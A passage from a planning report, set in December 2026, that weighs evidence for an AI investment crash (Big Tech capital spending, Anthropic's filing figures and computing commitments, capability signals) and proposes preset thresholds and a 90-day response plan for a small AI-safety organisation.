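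However, the companies announced these plans before the worst of November, and they increasingly need outside money to carry them out. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta is seeking $95 billion (Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026)). A fall in share prices can affect construction budgets more easily now than when profits covered them. A decision by either company to postpone its sale would be a better warning than another fall in Nvidia's share price.

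Published accounts confirm a crash slowly. The definition suggested earlier requires two consecutive quarters in which capital spending is at least 30% lower than a year before. Suppose these four companies spend $232 billion in the last quarter of 2026, as they have told investors to expect, and then cut by 15% every quarter:

| Quarter | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $133 billion | $197 billion | +48% |
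| Second | $172 billion | $168 billion | −3% |
| Third | $210 billion | $142 billion | −32% |
| Fourth | $232 billion | $121 billion | −48% |

The companies would publish the last of these figures around the end of January 2028, about a year after the cuts began. The definition is useful for judging afterwards whether a crash happened, but an organisation needs an earlier signal to act on.

### The labs' revenue, losses and cash

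Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November gives the clearest view of a lab's finances. The company's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.56 billion in the second and $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The dollar increase also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

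Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, at a high price, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company also told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. If so, the loss came partly from strong demand, but Anthropic made this claim to people it hoped would buy its shares.

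The net loss is much more misleading, because it shrank from $66.3 billion to $23.3 billion while the operating result got worse. About $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to the research firm Sacra. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). If the valuation fell, any notes still outstanding would produce a paper gain, so a lab could report a better net result in a bust.

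Press figures for Anthropic's computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things:

| Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $320 billion | Obligations in the amended filing's main table |
| $518 billion | Spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential draft |
| $807 billion | MarketWatch's estimate, which mixes firm commitments with possible spending |
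| **$895.4 billion** | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | A later count of the same commitments |

The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains the first and fourth figures, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares the second and third, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives the last. A planner should use $895.4 billion, Anthropic's own total when it published its third-quarter results. That total excludes another $150–175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts.

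The dates of Anthropic's payments matter more than the total. About $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share offering has since added $81 billion. It can therefore make the first year's payments even if revenue is lower than expected. After that, the commitments average about $116 billion a year, or 1.7 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so its revenue needs to grow a lot more.

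Revenue could also fall quickly. Customers who pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and two customers provided about a fifth (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026)).

OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so outsiders rely on leaks. *Nvidia Aktie* relays a report that attributed OpenAI's 20% revenue shortfall partly to a weak start for its GPT-6.2 model and partly to competition from Anthropic. Any part of the shortfall caused by customers moving to Anthropic isn't evidence about total demand for AI. A planner should look at the labs' combined revenue before drawing conclusions from one lab's results.

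### Capability measures

The best measure is an outside test that the organisation chose before the new models were released. METR's November finding that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed is close to this, but it covers only Anthropic and relies largely on non-public evidence.

Labs' own measures are weaker evidence. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and Mint reports that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But a lab can write far more code without building much better models. Anthropic also warns that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. This warning is more relevant because meeting the definition would affect Anthropic's safety duties, though it is still the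 company's own estimate.

Capability results also arrive too late to show the effects of a crash. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) notes that Anthropic buys some of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Next summer's models would therefore still benefit from orders placed before the crash.

A lab short of cash could cut research, which would slow AI progress before the lab's revenue fell. Anthropic used less than a third of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 to serve customers, so it could cut training sharply and still maintain its revenue for a while. A planner watching only revenue would miss the change. The split of computing between research and serving customers is therefore worth checking each quarter.

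### Which scenario fits the evidence in December 2026

The evidence fits a continued boom with a steep fall in prices. Capital spending plans have barely changed. Lab financing is mixed. Anthropic completed a record share offering, but OpenAI had to lower its target. The available evidence on capabilities points to faster progress.

The conclusion about investment is firm up to the end of October and much weaker after that. Loans have become more expensive, the biggest companies need outside finance, and none has published a full 2027 budget since prices fell in November. Their results in late January will be the first good test. The conclusion about capabilities is less firm, because the strongest evidence comes from one lab and from work done before the price fall could have had much effect.

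A group should still raise its odds of a crash. Suppose it put the chance of an investment crash at 35% before October, and thinks a price fall like this one is twice as likely when such a crash is coming. Its estimate rises to

(0.35 × 2) / (0.35 × 2 + 0.65) = 52%

The factor of two is a guess. But in the earlier invented comparison of three projects, evaluators inside labs remained the best choice up to 57%, so even this large update wouldn't change the group's main project. It would justify checking the group's reserve and draft bill.

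### Setting thresholds in advance

People find reasons to ignore a warning once it arrives, so they should agree on numerical thresholds while they are still calm. Each threshold should be based on closing prices or published accounts, and it needs a review date and a named person to check it.

It also helps to test each threshold on an earlier sell-off. In April 2025, President Trump's new tariffs caused a market panic. The Nasdaq-100 had peaked above 22,000 in February. On 4 April it closed more than 20% below that peak, and three days later it touched 16,542. By late June it was back at a record, and the big technology companies' capital spending kept rising all year. A rule defining an AI crash as a close 20% below the index's record would have given a false alarm.

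The thresholds below are examples, and the exact numbers are judgements.

| Threshold | On 4 December 2026 | In April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 closes at least 20% below its record | Not crossed; about 14% below | Crossed: false alarm |
| Oracle's default insurance stays above 500 basis points for 20 trading days | Not crossed; 356 in late November | Not crossed |
| The four largest spenders cut their combined annual plans by 15% | Not crossed; down 0.3% | Not crossed |
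| OpenAI or Anthropic ends a funding round with less than half of its original target | Undecided | Not crossed |
| No model released in 12 months clearly beats earlier ones on chosen tests | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The word "original" matters in the fourth row because, without it, a lab could avoid the threshold by lowering its target. OpenAI's $11 billion is 55% of its reduced target of about $20 billion but only 37% of the original $30 billion or so.

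The price threshold is worth keeping despite the false alarm, because it is the only one likely to give early notice. On 4 December the index needed to fall only another 7% to cross it. An organisation should use it to trigger cheaper actions. Suppose closing a project would save $500,000 if investment crashes but cost $1 million to reverse if it doesn't. Closing it saves money on average only if the chance of a crash is above two-thirds, and a price fall alone can't justify that much confidence. Telephoning donors costs almost nothing, so it makes sense at much lower odds.

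So the 90-day plan below should start when the price or credit threshold is crossed, but steps that are hard to undo should wait until the spending or financing threshold is crossed. The capability test then helps to distinguish a crash in which AI progress continues from one in which it stalls.

### The first 90 days

This plan is an untested suggestion. It assumes a small organisation that has at least one agreement with a lab and some donors whose wealth depends on AI.

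In week one, it should:

1. Check the figure against the agreed source and write down the date.
2. Ask each senior person to record their own odds of an investment crash before they discuss it, so that the most confident speaker doesn't set everyone's estimate.
3. Pause new leases and job advertisements for 30 days, but honour every offer already made.
4. Ask the donors with AI wealth what they still expect to give in the next year, and when.
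5. Copy any tools and test results that its lab contracts allow it to keep.
6. Call the sponsors of its draft bill if the event fits the problem the bill addresses.

If journalists call, it can use the statement it prepared beforehand.

By the end of the first month, the organisation should have a second budget that assumes gifts linked to AI fall by half. It can then decide how much of its reserve it would spend and on which projects. It should ask each lab what will happen to its access at the next renewal, and tell its contacts at an attorney general's office or cloud company what it is worried about. It should also look for researchers leaving the labs and for cheap computing, on contracts of six months or less.

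Month three is the time for larger decisions, because the big companies will have published at least one new set of quarterly results by then. If the plan started in early December, the late-January results would arrive more than a month before those decisions.

| What the new results show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Spending plans are roughly intact | Treat it as a price fall and end the pause |
| Plans are down at least 15%, and new models keep improving | Plan for a crash with continued progress: move staff towards independent testing and ready proposals, and watch for shorter safety tests at labs |
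| Plans are down at least 15%, and new models disappoint | Do the same for now, but protect long-term research; three months is too short to confirm a stall |

Throughout the 90 days, the organisation shouldn't dismiss specialists who would take a year to replace, interrupt research it has already paid for, or end a working agreement with a lab. It should keep its reserve in cash, because trying to buy AI shares at the bottom of the market would add to the risk the reserve exists to cover. It should also leave its published forecasts unchanged and grade them on the usual date.

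The rule for stopping the plan should be stricter than the rule for starting it, or a volatile week could switch the plan on and off. For example, the organisation could stop if the Nasdaq-100 closes within 10% of its record for 20 trading days in a row and no big company has cut its spending plans. With the October record, the plan would start at a close of about 25,090 or lower and could stop only after 20 consecutive closes above 28,225. If the plan started because of credit, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt should also have to fall back below 400 basis points and stay there for 20 days.

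In 2025, this rule would have started the plan on 4 April and stopped it in early June. An organisation that had paused hiring and called its donors would have lost little, but one that had closed a programme in the first week would have been trying to rebuild it when the index was at a record high.

To reverse the plan, the organisation reopens its vacancies, returns unspent money to the reserve, lets the short contracts run out and tells its donors and sponsors that the alarm is over. It should keep the copied tools, the second budget and any better terms it obtained from a lab. It can also review the threshold that misfired, but only after the plan has ended, because people who change a threshold during a sell-off tend to pick a number that suits what they already want to do.
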